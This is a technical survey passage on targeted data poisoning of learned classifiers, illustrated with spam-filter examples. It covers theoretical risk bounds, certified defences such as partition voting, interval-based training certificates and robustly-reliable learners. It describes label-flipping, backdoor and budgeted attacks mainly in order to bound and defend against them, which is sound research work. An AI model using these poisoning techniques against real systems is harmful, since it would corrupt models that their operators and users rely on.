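An untargeted attacker has to pick one poisoned training set S' for all test inputs, while a targeted attacker can pick a different one for each. The risk under a targeted attack is therefore at least as high as under an untargeted one. Because each S' can produce a different filter, *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) defines risk for the learner rather than for any single filter.

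Gao and colleagues also attacked four kinds of model on real data and found that the more accurate ones, such as convolutional neural networks, could be more vulnerable. Two common ways of discouraging a model from memorising its data did not help. More recently, *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* measured robustness as the smallest number of training labels an attacker must change before some linear classifier fits the altered data and gives the target the wrong label. Changing two labels out of thousands was enough for a classifier to label one handwritten 0 as a 4. This measure is pessimistic because training might produce a different classifier. Computing it exactly is also NP-complete.

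### Budgets that shrink relative to the data

Gao and colleagues proved the first general guarantees for this game. They showed that any class that is learnable without an attack remains learnable with one if the class contains a perfect classifier and the attacker can replace only b of the n training examples, where b/n goes to zero as n grows. For example, b could be √n.

Their simplest learner trains on a random sample of √(n/b) examples. With a million examples (n) and 1,000 replacements (b), it uses about 32. The chance that any of the 32 is poisoned is at most 3.2%, and this falls towards zero as n grows. The attacker must not see which examples are chosen, or they could poison exactly those. A second learner avoids this weakness by splitting all the data into √(nb) blocks, training a model on each and taking a majority vote. In the same example, this gives about 31,600 blocks of 32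 examples, and the attacker can poison at most 1,000 blocks. The vote also provides certificates of stability, which the next section describes.

Gao and colleagues proved that some learners fail almost completely if the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, however small. Their example has two parallel rings of points in three-dimensional space, with positive labels on the upper ring and negative labels on the lower one. The attacker flips the labels on a short arc around the target test input and on the opposite arc of the other ring. A tilted plane now separates the altered data perfectly, so the data look like an unaltered sample from a different problem. A learner that becomes arbitrarily accurate on every problem with unaltered data must follow the tilted plane, so it misclassifies the target. The attack works for nearly every target on the rings.

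### A fixed share with a perfect classifier

Hanneke and colleagues showed that a learner can avoid this result by giving up some accuracy on clean data. When the class contains a perfect classifier, the lowest achievable adversarial risk is of order dη, and a deterministic learner attains it.

The learner again takes a majority vote, but the size of its blocks depends on η and not on the amount of data. Suppose the company now has 100,000 training messages and the attacker can change 0.1% of them, or 100. The learner makes 700 blocks of about 143 messages and trains a filter on each. The attacker can spoil at most 100 filters, so a wrong majority needs at least 250 errors from filters the attacker didn't touch. When d = 10, each of those filters errs on at most about 7% of mail, which limits how many messages can fool 250 of them at once. Larger blocks would make the filters more accurate,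 but there would be fewer filters and the attacker could spoil a larger share of them. With 100 million messages the blocks would still hold about 143 each, so the error never goes to zero, which is how the learner avoids the trap with the rings.

The vote usually produces a model outside the original class. For linear classifiers, Hanneke and colleagues also give a learner that stays inside the class, but its risk bound is of order d³η. With d = 10 and η = 0.1%, d³η is 100%, so the bound is uninformative.

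The ten-word filters show why no learner can avoid the factor d. Suppose each message contains exactly one of the ten words, and nine of the words are rare, each occurring in 0.05% of mail. The training set has about 50 examples of each rare word. An attacker who knows that the next message contains a particular rare word can relabel all 50 of its examples and still have changes left. The learner will then be wrong if it follows the labels, and can only guess if it ignores them. All nine rare words are vulnerable to this attack, and together they occur in 0.45% of mail. An attacker who had to choose one S' without knowing the test message could relabel the examples of only two rare words, which occur in 0.1% of mail.

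Hanneke and colleagues also separate two ways the learner can fail. Its prediction may be wrong without any attack, or an attack may be able to change it. The adversarial risk is at least the larger of these two probabilities and at most their sum. A filter with 2% error whose predictions an attacker could change on 3% of mail has an adversarial risk between 3% and 5%. An attacker can never change the predictions of a filter that labels everything "good", but that filter is useless because it blocks nothing.

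### The poisoned coin

In practice there is often no perfect classifier. Suppose half the staff want a certain newsletter and half call it spam, and nothing in the message shows who will read it. Predicting the next label is then like predicting a fair coin toss, and no filter can do better than 50% error. Hanneke and colleagues reduce the problem to predicting a coin toss. The attacker picks the coin's bias, sees n training tosses and the toss to be predicted, and changes up to a fraction η of the training tosses.

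Suppose the training set has 10,000 copies of the newsletter, the attacker can relabel 100, and the filter follows the majority. The number of spam labels will typically be within 50 or so of 5,000. If the next reader wants the newsletter, the attacker tries to make spam the majority label, and if the reader doesn't want it, the attacker does the opposite. This works about 98% of the time, so the error rises from 50% to about 98%.

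A cleverer deterministic rule would not protect the filter. Any such rule must predict 0 after a run of only 0s and 1 after a run of only 1s, or it fails even without an attack. The probability that the rule predicts 1 changes continuously as the coin's bias moves from one extreme to the other, so it equals one half at some bias. A theorem of Talagrand's implies that, at that bias, almost every sequence of n tosses can be given the opposite prediction by changing a number of tosses of order √n, up to a logarithmic factor. This is a vanishing share of the data as n grows, and it lets the attacker win with probability close to 1.

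This is a worst case, but the same paper also shows that if the best classifier in the class has error OPT, a deterministic learner can guarantee an adversarial risk of at most C·OPT plus a term of order dη, for some constant C. The coin example shows that C must be at least 2, so the bound guarantees almost nothing when OPT is near 50%, though it can still be useful when OPT is small.

Randomness helps the learner in the coin example. Chornomaz and colleagues consider a learner that draws about 1/η tosses at random and predicts the majority outcome among them. With η = 1%, the newsletter filter uses 100 of the 10,000 labels. On average, the attacker has changed one of those 100, and one vote seldom decides the majority, so the error rises only to about 58%.

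They also prove that no learner can do much better. If a learner does well without an attack, how often it predicts "spam" must rise from low to high as the share of spam labels goes from 40% to 60%. If this frequency rises from 0 to 100% and we divide the range into ten steps of two percentage points, the frequency must rise by at least 10 points in one of the steps. The attacker chooses a coin in the middle of that step, then lowers the share of spam labels by one point when the next label is "spam" and raises it by one point when it isn't. This adds about five points of error. For a general η, the range has a width of order √η and the steps a width of order η, so the added error is of order √η.

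A class with VC dimension d can contain d separate coins. With ten newsletters as the coins and 100,000 messages, each newsletter has about 10,000 copies. An attacker who controls 0.1% of all messages can spend the whole budget on the target newsletter and change 1% of its copies. The effective budget is therefore dη, and the added error is of order √(dη). In the proof, the attacker draws each newsletter's bias at random, because if the biases followed a pattern, the learner might work out one from the other nine. More data does not remove the problem, because for every learner there is a single distribution on which the attacker can force this much added error at infinitely many training set sizes.

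### Random choice weighted by training loss

Majority votes over small samples work for a coin, but in general a model trained on a small sample might change completely when a few examples change. Chornomaz and colleagues instead choose a classifier h at random, with a probability that depends on L(h), its error rate on the training set:

$$\Pr[\text{choose } h] \propto e^{-t\,L(h)}, \qquad t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{\eta}}$$

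Here m is the number of classifiers. For the 1,024 ten-word filters and η = 0.1%, t is about 83. A filter whose training error is one percentage point higher than another's is chosen 43% as often. A larger t would favour the best filters more strongly but give the attacker more influence. Changing 0.1% of the messages moves each filter's training error by at most 0.1 percentage points, so its probability of being chosen changes by a factor of at most 1.18.

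The same rule is a standard tool in differential privacy, where it is called the exponential mechanism. An algorithm is differentially private if changing one person's record barely alters the probability of any output, so the output reveals little about that person. A weaker form of the guarantee holds when a group of records changes. Poisoned examples are in effect such a group, so a learner that protects privacy in this way also limits what a small number of them can do.

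For infinite classes, the learner uses a small random sample to pick a finite set of representative classifiers, then applies the rule to those. The added error is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors, which matches the lower bound.

The result holds even if the attacker sees the learner's random bits before poisoning the data. Suppose the learner would call the target "spam" with probability 70% on the clean training set, and the worst attack lowers this to 60%. The learner draws a random number between 0 and 1 and answers "spam" if it is at most the probability for the training set it receives. An attacker who knows the number can change the answer only if it lies between 0.6 and 0.7. This happens 10% of the time, so the attacker does no better than one who doesn't know the number. The attacker must choose the coin in step 1, before the number is drawn, and so cannot use the number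 to choose a coin that defeats the resulting deterministic learner. A company would lose this protection if it published its random bits and then let an attacker shape the whole stream of mail.

### How large the differences are

The table compares the orders of the best achievable error, without constants or logarithms.

| Attacker | Perfect classifier in the class? | Order of error | d = 10, η = 0.1% |
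|---|---|---|---|
| Does not know the test input | Yes | η | 0.1% |
| Knows the test input | Yes | dη | 1% |
| Knows the test input | No | √(dη), added to OPT | 10% |

These figures show how the error scales and are not forecasts. With a perfect classifier, the proofs place the worst-case risk of the best learner between 0.03% and 42%. Without a perfect classifier, the lower bound on the added error is about 0.3%, while the general upper bound is above 100% and therefore uninformative. For d = 10, the upper bound drops below 100% only when the attacker controls less than about one example in 2.3 million. The bound for finite classes is tighter, limiting the added error to about 45% for the 1,024 filters and 100,000 messages. Hanneke and colleagues did not try to optimise their constants and leave closing the gap as an open problem.

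When a perfect classifier exists, a defender who cuts the attacker's share of the training data to a tenth also cuts the error to a tenth. When none exists, the same improvement in the worst case requires cutting the attacker's share to a hundredth.

### Whether the two games separate integrity from availability

In typical cases, untargeted error reflects a loss of availability and targeted error reflects a loss of integrity, which matches how NIST classifies poisoning. A mail filter is unusable if it misfiles a third of all mail. If it misfiles only one chosen advert, it works normally for everyone except the person who receives that advert.

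Both games count errors in either direction equally. A targeted attack can therefore harm availability, as when the bidder blocks a rival's message, and an untargeted attacker can harm integrity by using the whole budget to let one kind of spam through. Low overall error does not establish availability for each user either, since in the newsletter example 98% of mail is filed correctly but one supplier may reach nobody.

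Low targeted error doesn't establish integrity, because the target in the game is a random draw from D. An adversarial risk of 1% means 1% of messages are vulnerable on average. A real spammer chooses which advert to send, and if they can find one among the vulnerable 1%, they may succeed every time. The bound helps the company only to the extent that such messages are hard to find or of no use to the spammer.

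The learner in these games must also answer every time. A filter that marked the disputed newsletter "unsure" would lose, although that may be the most useful answer for a reader when the staff are evenly split. Because the guarantee is an average over messages, the company cannot tell from a win which of its filter's answers it can rely on.

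## Certificates that an attack could not have changed a prediction

A certificate of stability is a proof that no attack within a stated budget could have changed the filter's prediction for a particular message. Some researchers obtain certificates by designing a learner in which each training example has a small effect that is easy to count. Others keep the ordinary learner and calculate the range of models that an attacker could have made it produce.

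### Counting votes

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, used a majority vote much like those in the previous section, but they derive a separate guarantee for each test input from the votes on it. Their learner works as follows:

1. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k parts, using only that example's content and label.
2. The learner trains one model on each part.
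3. Every model votes on the test input, and the class with the most votes wins. If two classes tie, the one that comes first in a fixed order wins.

For images, the rule adds up the pixel values, divides the total by k and uses the remainder as the part number. Adding or removing one example cannot move any other example to a different part, so it changes only one model and at most one vote. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed.

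If class c wins with n_c votes, the prediction can tolerate this many insertions and deletions:

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbf{1}[c' \text{ beats } c \text{ in a tie}]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

The margin is divided by two because changing one filter's vote can take a vote from the winner and give it to a rival. Suppose the company splits its 1,000 messages into 100 parts, and 70 of the resulting filters call a new message good while 30 call it spam. After 20 changes to the training set, the vote could be 50 to 50. If ties go to "good", the message still reaches the inbox, and an attacker would need 21 changes to stop it. If ties go to "spam", the prediction is guaranteed to hold for only 19 changes.

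Replacing an example can count as two changes, because it removes one example and inserts another. If the new message belongs to a different part, one filter loses an honest example, another gains a planted one, and both votes may change. A tolerance of 20 changes therefore covers ten replaced messages. Relabelling a message can also count as two changes, because the label helps determine the message's part. For attackers who can change only labels, Levine and Feizi assign messages to parts by content alone, so each change affects only one vote.

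The company has only the set it received, S', so it cannot count the votes that the clean set S would have produced. The votes from S' are enough, because turning S' back into S takes the same number of changes as the attacker made. If up to 20 changes to S' could not alter the result of the vote, and the attacker made no more than 20, the clean set would have led to the same answer.

The certificate can also cover backdoors, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the trigger must fail when the training data are clean. The spammer in the first section planted ten harmless messages from one address and later sent adverts from it. Those messages can affect at most ten of the 100 filters. If filters trained on clean data would have voted 70 to 30 to block such an advert, the filters trained on the poisoned data still block it by at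 least 60 to 40.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object). The last column gives the number of insertions and deletions at which half the test images still had a correct prediction with a certificate.

| Training set | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated for half the test images |
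|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 images | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST, 60,000 images | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

These were the first certificates against attackers who can insert and remove any training examples. When the training set is split into 3,000 parts, each model is trained on only about 20 digits, so it is right only half the time. On CIFAR-10, nine changes amount to 0.018% of the training set.

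*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extended the method by using each example in several models according to a fixed plan, which gave stronger certificates. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on any such defence. If a learner needs at least m examples to classify an input correctly, a training set of n examples can tolerate only about n/m poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. If the conjecture is true, both voting methods are within a constant factor of the best possible, provided they train their models with the learner that needs the fewest examples. Levine and Feizi's results show how much the choice of learner matters. When every CIFAR-10 model could also learn from all the images without their labels, the vote was 89% accurate and half the test images tolerated 392 changed labels. This assumes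 that the attacker cannot alter the images.

### Passing intervals through training and prediction

FullCert, the method of Lorenz and colleagues, analyses a single model trained in the usual way, so a company need not replace its filter with 100 weaker ones. The attacker may slightly change every number in every training example and in the test input. FullCert certifies an answer only if every reachable model gives the correct label on every reachable test input. The attacker could produce infinitely many training sets, so FullCert replaces each uncertain number with an interval that contains all its possible values.

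A simple example is a filter that multiplies one feature of a message, x, by a single weight, w, and labels the message spam if the result exceeds 0.5. The only training message has x = 1 and a target score of 1. Training starts at w = 0.5, and each step subtracts half of the gradient (wx − 1)x from w to reduce the squared error. The attacker can shift x by up to 0.1 in training and again at test time.

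1. The training feature x is between 0.9 and 1.1, so the score wx is between 0.45 and 0.55.
2. The error wx − 1 is between −0.55 and −0.45. Multiplying by x puts the gradient between −0.605 and −0.405.
3. Subtracting half the gradient puts the new weight between 0.7025 and 0.8025.
4. A second training step, starting from that whole range, puts the weight between about 0.755 and 1.005.
5. A test message with x′ between 0.9 and 1.1 then scores between about 0.68 and 1.11. All these scores exceed 0.5, so the answer "spam" has a certificate.

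The intervals include every value the attacker can cause, so the certificate is sound. The one exception Lorenz and colleagues acknowledge is that their software does not control rounding errors, but they expect the effect to be negligible.

The FullCert experiments used very small changes. On Two-Moons, an artificial dataset of two interleaved half circles, the attacker could move each coordinate by up to 0.001 in both training and test data. FullCert proved that the model would still answer correctly on 75% of test points. On MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7, with changes of up to 0.0001 per pixel, the figure was 60%, and guessing would be right about half the time. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of one grey level in an ordinary image file. Certified accuracy, the share of test inputs with a provably correct answer, was higher when the model had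 first learned from 100 examples that the attacker could not change.

### Why the intervals widen

The intervals in the one-weight example are much too wide. After one training step, the attacker can move the weight only between 0.7475 and 0.75, but the computed interval is 40 times wider. The gradient contains x twice, and the effects of changing x largely cancel out. Interval arithmetic misses this because it treats the two appearances of x as separate numbers, as if one could be 0.9 while the other was 1.1.

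The weight update has the same problem. Suppose x is exactly 1, but earlier poisoning has left w in a range of width 0.1. The new weight is w − 0.5(w − 1), or 0.5w + 0.5, so the true width shrinks to 0.05. Interval subtraction instead adds the width of half the gradient to the width of w, giving 0.15. Lorenz and colleagues show that, as a result, the parameter intervals can never shrink during training. Once the intervals include the best parameter values, the calculation may diverge even though ordinary training would converge. So FullCert works best with few training steps and small updates.

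*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) reduces this error by solving each training step exactly. For every parameter, an optimisation program finds the smallest and largest values the step could produce, subject to all the equations linking the data, the gradient and the old parameters. A model with m parameters needs 2m such calculations per step. The method carries only these ranges into the next step. In the one-weight example, the range after two steps is 0.845 to 0.896, about a fifth as wide as the one from interval arithmetic.

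The improvement is greater against larger attacks. In a Two-Moons test where only the training data could change, MIBP-Cert and FullCert had almost the same certified accuracy for changes of up to 0.0001. For changes of up to 0.01, MIBP-Cert reached 81.4% and FullCert 71.5%, and FullCert's results varied much more between training runs. However, MIBP-Cert can require much more computation when batches and changes are larger. During the first two training steps, the optimiser explored four branches of the problem with ten examples per batch and changes of 0.01, but 174,552 with 100 examples per batch and changes of 0.1.

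MIBP-Cert can also handle unintentional errors. Lorenz and colleagues trained a model on a health survey of 714 people over 50 and considered the possibility that respondents had overstated their mental health by up to one grade. Such errors could not have changed 91.5% of the predictions. But even if the survey was accurate, the model was right for only 56.3% of people, so at least 35% of its predictions were both stable and wrong. The next section discusses this problem.

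### Attackers who control a limited number of examples

A spammer usually has full control over a few messages and none over the rest. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) adapts the interval method to attackers who can change at most n examples in each training batch. Its method, Abstract Gradient Training, finds the n examples whose alteration could move the gradient furthest, separately for each parameter. The resulting bounds are valid but pessimistic, because a real attacker has to use the same n examples for all parameters.

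If the attacker can replace examples entirely, a single extreme example could change the gradient by any amount, so the learner must clip each example's contribution to between −κ and κ. With ten replacements in a batch of 1,000, the direct effect on a parameter's average gradient is at most 0.02κ. A larger κ interferes less with ordinary learning but gives the attacker more influence.

*Abstract Gradient Training*, the 2025 account of the full framework, also assumes fixed starting parameters, settings and order of examples, which the voting method handles differently. A certificate therefore applies to one training run, and retraining with a new random seed requires a new certificate. Although the calculation allows n changes in every batch, a certificate for the whole training set covers only n changes in total, because all of them might fall in the same batch.

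The models in these experiments were larger than FullCert's one-weight illustration but small by current standards, and the larger ones had most of their parameters fixed in advance:

| Task | What the learner trained | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting household electricity use | A network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons | Small changes to as many as all 10,000 examples | The bound on average error was still informative |
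| Detecting disease in retinal scans | The last layer of a network with two convolutional layers and a 100-unit layer | 600 wrong labels in a batch of 6,000 | Certified accuracy fell to the model's accuracy before this round of training |
| The same scans, with a backdoor | The same layer | Test images altered by up to 0.009, even with no poisoning | Certified accuracy fell below 50% |

In the retinal task, half of each batch consisted of scans showing a rare condition, and the 600 wrong labels affected a fifth of those scans. The backdoor result reflects how hard it is to certify against changes to training and test data together. The model's vulnerability to altered test images had already removed most of the guarantee before the attacker poisoned any training data.

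Sosnin and colleagues also compared their method, Abstract Gradient Training, on MNIST with Levine and Feizi's vote, against an attacker who changes labels. Abstract Gradient Training took a few seconds, while the 3,000 voting models took about 20 hours, but the vote had higher certified accuracy at every attack size. Abstract Gradient Training is more useful for a company that wants to examine the learner it already has, since training with it usually takes less than twice as long.

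*Abstract Gradient Training* also compares interval arithmetic with exact calculation, in a test with 128 training points, one wrong label and a model with ten parameters. Interval arithmetic took two seconds and gave parameter ranges with a total width of 339.7. Exact calculation over the whole training run took 54 minutes and reduced the total width to 15.3. The problem was small enough to check by flipping each label in turn and retraining, and every exact bound matched the effect of a real flip. Some safe predictions still had no certificate, because separate ranges for the ten parameters allow combinations that no single flip can produce.

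In February 2026, *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* removed this gap by putting the attack, the training run and the test prediction into one optimisation problem. If the solver finishes, it either proves that the prediction is safe or produces a poisoned training set that changes it. When the earlier interval methods fail to find a proof, an attack may or may not exist. So far, exact certification works for small, linear models.

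### Guarantees that hold with high probability

RAB (Weber, Xu and colleagues) and BagFlip (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni) cover changes to both training data and test inputs. Each trains many models on randomly altered versions of the data and takes a vote. If the random alterations are large compared with the attacker's, the clean and poisoned data produce nearly the same mixture of models, so a clear majority is unlikely to change.

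RAB limits the combined change to all the pixels in the training set, measured as a single distance, and doesn't allow the attacker to change labels. According to Levine and Feizi, the largest certificate in RAB's 2020 version covered a distance of two pixels across 13,007 MNIST images. BagFlip limits how many features and labels the attacker can change, but not the size of each change. It needs features with a fixed set of possible values, such as black or white pixels.

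Lorenz and colleagues compared BagFlip with FullCert and found that each worked against the attacks it was designed for but not against the other's. BagFlip also required training 1,000 models, compared with one for FullCert.

"Probability" here refers to the defender's random choices. The proofs concern the vote that infinitely many random models would produce, which the defender estimates from a limited sample of models. If the sample is misleading, the certificate is false. If the chance of this is 0.1% for each message, a company that certifies 10,000 messages should expect up to ten false certificates. An attacker who learned which models the company had drawn could look for the messages with false certificates. Levine and Feizi's certificates and the interval methods do not have this weakness, because they hold for every attack within the budget.

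### Why exact answers are hard to compute

Exact certification is difficult even without neural networks. The label-flipping measure in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, discussed in the previous section, is NP-complete to compute, so no algorithm can compute it in polynomial time in every case unless P = NP.

A small spam example shows the idea of the proof. A linear filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and calls the message spam if the total is not negative. The training set contains:

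- the one-word messages "win", "cash" and "now", all labelled good
- the messages "win cash prize", "cash now prize" and "win now prize", all labelled spam.

The attacker wants the message "prize" to count as good, so "prize" must have a negative weight. "Win cash prize" can then count as spam only if "win" or "cash" has a positive weight. But a message with only that word would also count as spam, so the attacker must change its label. The same applies to the other two pairs. The attacker could instead relabel a three-word message, but relabelling one of its words takes no more label changes.

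The attacker therefore needs a set of words that includes at least one from each pair. Two words are enough here. For an arbitrary list of pairs, finding the smallest such set is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete.

The published proof sketch also lets the filter add a constant to every score, which leaves a gap in the proof. With a constant of −1 and a weight of 0.5 for every word, the filter fits all six labels and classifies "prize" as good, even though the attacker has changed no labels. Adding enough blank messages labelled spam fixes this, because the constant then can't be negative unless the attacker relabels all of them.

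The exact number is hard to find, so the paper calculates a lower and an upper limit. For the lower limit, it splits the training data into small groups, solves the problem exactly for each and adds the results. For the upper limit, it adds many copies of the target with the attacker's label, trains a classifier and counts the original labels that the classifier gets wrong. On census data with 80,136 training examples, the average limits were 87 and 2,542 labels. On 11 of the 15 datasets, the average lower limit was less than one label, so it guaranteed very little.

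Even a high lower limit is a certificate only for a learner that fits every training label. Many learners do not, and an attacker might change their predictions with fewer labels. Levine and Feizi avoid this problem by choosing a learner whose tolerance anyone can find by counting votes.

### What stability gives integrity and availability

For integrity, a certificate is more useful than the average guarantees in the previous section because it applies to the message that the spammer actually sends, even if they chose it carefully. If the clean filter would have blocked the advert and the certificate covers the spammer's budget, poisoning cannot get it through. The spammer can still look for an advert without a certificate, or for one that the clean filter would have let through anyway.

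For availability, the most relevant figure is certified accuracy over a whole test set. If 90% of test messages each have a correct prediction that no permitted attack can change, no such attack can reduce accuracy on that test set below 90%. Levine and Feizi's MNIST result therefore shows that no attack with 509 insertions or deletions could reduce accuracy on the test images below 50%. This limits the damage, although a system with 50% accuracy would be of little use.

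The true damage may be much smaller, because certified accuracy lets the attacker choose a new poisoned training set for each test input. Suppose five filters vote on three good messages, and each message gets three correct votes:

| Message | Filters that vote correctly |
|---|---|
| Invoice | 1, 2, 3 |
| Newsletter | 3, 4, 5 |
| Bid | 1, 2, 4 |

One planted example can spoil any one filter, which is enough to block any one of the three messages. No message therefore has a certificate, and certified accuracy is zero. But no filter supports all three messages, so at least one always gets through. A collective certificate covers a whole batch of predictions and can take this into account. *Abstract Gradient Training* notes that such certificates give tighter guarantees but take more computation.

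Certified accuracy also combines errors on good mail with errors on spam, but the company can measure it separately for each. Under attack, the filter will still deliver at least the certified share of good mail, which relates to availability, and block at least the certified share of spam, which relates to integrity. Like low overall error, neither share guarantees that mail from a particular supplier will be classified correctly.

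A system that answers only when it has a certificate creates another risk to availability. MIBP-Cert, for example, abstains if it cannot prove that one class wins for every possible model. An attacker may be able to cause abstentions without changing any answers. Suppose the company requires a tolerance of 20 changes, and ties go to "good". A message receives 70 votes for "good" and 30 for "spam". One planted example could make the vote 69 to 31, which tolerates only 19 changes. The answer would still be "good", but the filter would withhold it.

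The message is guaranteed to keep a certificate against 20 changes after an attacker has made 20 only if its clean vote is at least 90 to 10. This lead of 80 votes, which keeps the certified answer available, is twice the lead needed to keep the answer itself stable against 20 changes. On CIFAR-10, half the test images tolerated nine changes, so by the same calculation those images are guaranteed to keep a certificate against four changes after an attack of four.

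## Learners that guarantee correct answers or give no guarantee

A classifier that answers "negative" to every input is stable, because no change to the training data can alter its answers. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) uses this classifier to show that an answer can be certified as stable and still be wrong. As a spam filter, it would label every message good. If 95% of the messages in a test set are good, its certified accuracy is 95% whatever the attacker's budget, even though it lets all the spam through. Someone who receives a new message can't tell from a certificate of stability whether the filter has labeled that message correctly. The health-survey model in the previous section also made many predictions that were stable but wrong.

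Balcan and colleagues certify that a prediction is correct. Chornomaz and colleagues call this more demanding than their own targeted-poisoning game, which only requires a learner to be right often enough on average.

### A label and a level

For each test input x, a robustly-reliable learner returns a label y and a level η. The label is correct unless at least one of these conditions holds:

- The true rule is not in the class of classifiers that the learner considers.
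- The attacker has changed more than a share η of the training set.

The attacker may know x in advance, choose which examples to corrupt, and replace both their content and their labels. Write h\* for the true rule, H for the class of classifiers and S for the clean training set, which h\* labelled. The guarantee is then

$$h^*\in H \ \text{ and } \ S' \text{ differs from } S \text{ in at most a share } \eta \ \Rightarrow\ y=h^*(x).$$

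A negative level means that the learner gives no guarantee. Under this definition, the rule that labelled the clean training set determines the right answer, although the learner sees only the corrupted set S'.

An always-negative classifier that claims a level of zero or more for every input meets the definition only if the class contains no other classifier. A learner that never gives a guarantee meets the definition but is useless. Balcan and colleagues therefore also measure the robustly-reliable region, the set of inputs that keep a level of at least η whatever the attacker does within budget. Rivest and Sloan proposed a similar combination of reliability and usefulness in 1988, for error-free training data.

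### A threshold with two corrupted examples

The best possible learner keeps every classifier in the class that misclassifies at most a fraction η of S', and guarantees a label only where all these classifiers agree. The true rule makes no errors on S, so it misclassifies at most a fraction η of S' if the attacker stays within budget. The learner therefore keeps the true rule, and any label on which all the kept classifiers agree must be correct.

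Suppose the company gives each message a score from 0 to 1 and knows that messages above some threshold are spam. It has 100 training messages, with scores of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.00. Messages with scores up to 0.50 are good and the rest are spam, so the true threshold is between 0.50 and 0.51. The class contains every threshold, and the company wants protection against two corrupted examples.

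For each new message, the learner finds the fewest training errors that any threshold can make while calling the message good, and does the same for spam. It returns the label that needs fewer errors. The number of corruptions it can tolerate is one less than the larger error count, and if the two counts are equal it gives no guarantee. With clean data, the results are:

| Score of new message | Fewest errors if "good" | Fewest errors if "spam" | Answer | Corruptions tolerated |
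|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | 0 | 21 | good | 20 |
| 0.505 | 0 | 0 | none | no guarantee |
| 0.515 | 1 | 0 | spam | 0 |
| 0.535 | 3 | 0 | spam | 2 |
| 0.600 | 10 | 0 | spam | 9 |

Thresholds from 0.48 to 0.53 make at most two errors on the clean data. The learner therefore can't guarantee correct answers against two corruptions for messages scoring in that range, which is about 5% of the line.

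An attacker can move or resize this doubtful zone. Relabelling the messages at 0.49 and 0.50 as spam moves it to 0.46–0.51, and relabelling those at 0.51 and 0.52 as good moves it to 0.50–0.55. Replacing the messages at 0.50 and 0.51 with correctly labelled ones far from the threshold widens the zone to 7% of the line. Relabelling the messages at 0.10 and 0.90 shrinks it to 1%, because the true rule then makes the maximum number of errors allowed and every competing threshold makes more. Across all possible attacks, the attacker can cast doubt on any message between 0.46 and 0.55, about 9% of the line, but no answer with a two-corruption guarantee is ever wrong.

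The company has to pay attention to the level of each answer. After the attack that relabels 0.51 and 0.52, the learner wrongly calls a message at 0.515 good, but the answer's level is zero, so it is guaranteed only if the training data is uncorrupted. An attacker who exceeds the budget can break a guarantee. If they relabel the three messages from 0.48 to 0.50 as spam, the learner wrongly calls a new message at 0.50 spam and gives that answer a level of two, which guarantees it against only two corruptions.

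### The largest region a learner can guarantee

Balcan and colleagues prove that the best learner's robustly-reliable region is exactly

$$RR(S,h^*,\eta)=\text{Agree}\big(\{h\in H : h \text{ differs from } h^* \text{ on at most a share } 2\eta \text{ of } S\}\big),$$

where Agree means the inputs that all the listed classifiers label in the same way. A classifier that makes at most ηn errors on a corrupted set of n examples can differ from the true rule on at most 2ηn of the clean ones. Half of those differences can come from the allowed errors and half from the corruptions. In the threshold example, 2η is four messages, which gives the zone from 0.46 to 0.55.

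The same doubling shows why no other learner can do better. If two thresholds disagree about four training messages and about a new message, the attacker can relabel two of the four so that the result could have come from either threshold with two corruptions. A learner that guaranteed either label for the new message would be wrong in one of the two cases. This argument assumes that the guarantee never fails within the stated conditions. Allowing it to fail for a small fraction γ of clean training sets increases the average size of the region by at most about 2γ.

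The region's size depends on the class and on the distribution of inputs. For linear classifiers through the centre of a d-dimensional ball, with inputs spread evenly over the ball, the share of inputs outside the region is at most

$$\pi\sqrt d\,(2\eta+\tau),$$

where τ is an allowance for sampling error. With nine dimensions, 1% of the data poisoned and τ = 0.1%, this is just under 20%, so the learner guarantees more than 80% of inputs. The general bound needs on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/τ² examples, where δ is the chance of an unlucky sample. For δ = 1%, that is about 14 million examples, ignoring constants.

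In the ten-word example from the targeted-poisoning game, an attacker could make the learner guess on any of the 0.45% of mail that contained a rare word. The robustly-reliable learner gives no guarantee for that mail, so the reader knows which answers might be wrong.

Finding the level for one message takes two training runs. To force a label, the learner adds more copies of the new message with that label than there are training examples, then searches for the classifier with the fewest errors. That search can be slow. For linear classifiers on certain smooth distributions, Balcan and colleagues give a faster algorithm against an attacker who corrupts a random share of the examples. It finds one accurate classifier using a method designed for untargeted attacks. The true classifier must be at a small angle to this one, so the learner can guarantee its answers on inputs far enough from the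 boundary. The share of inputs without a guarantee is of order √d·η, up to logarithmic factors.

The analysis also covers companies that pay experts for labels. Here the learner asks for a label only when the classifiers it has kept so far disagree. An attacker who predicts these requests can concentrate all the corruption on them, but the final region is still as large as possible. The learner needs substantially fewer labels only when η is small.

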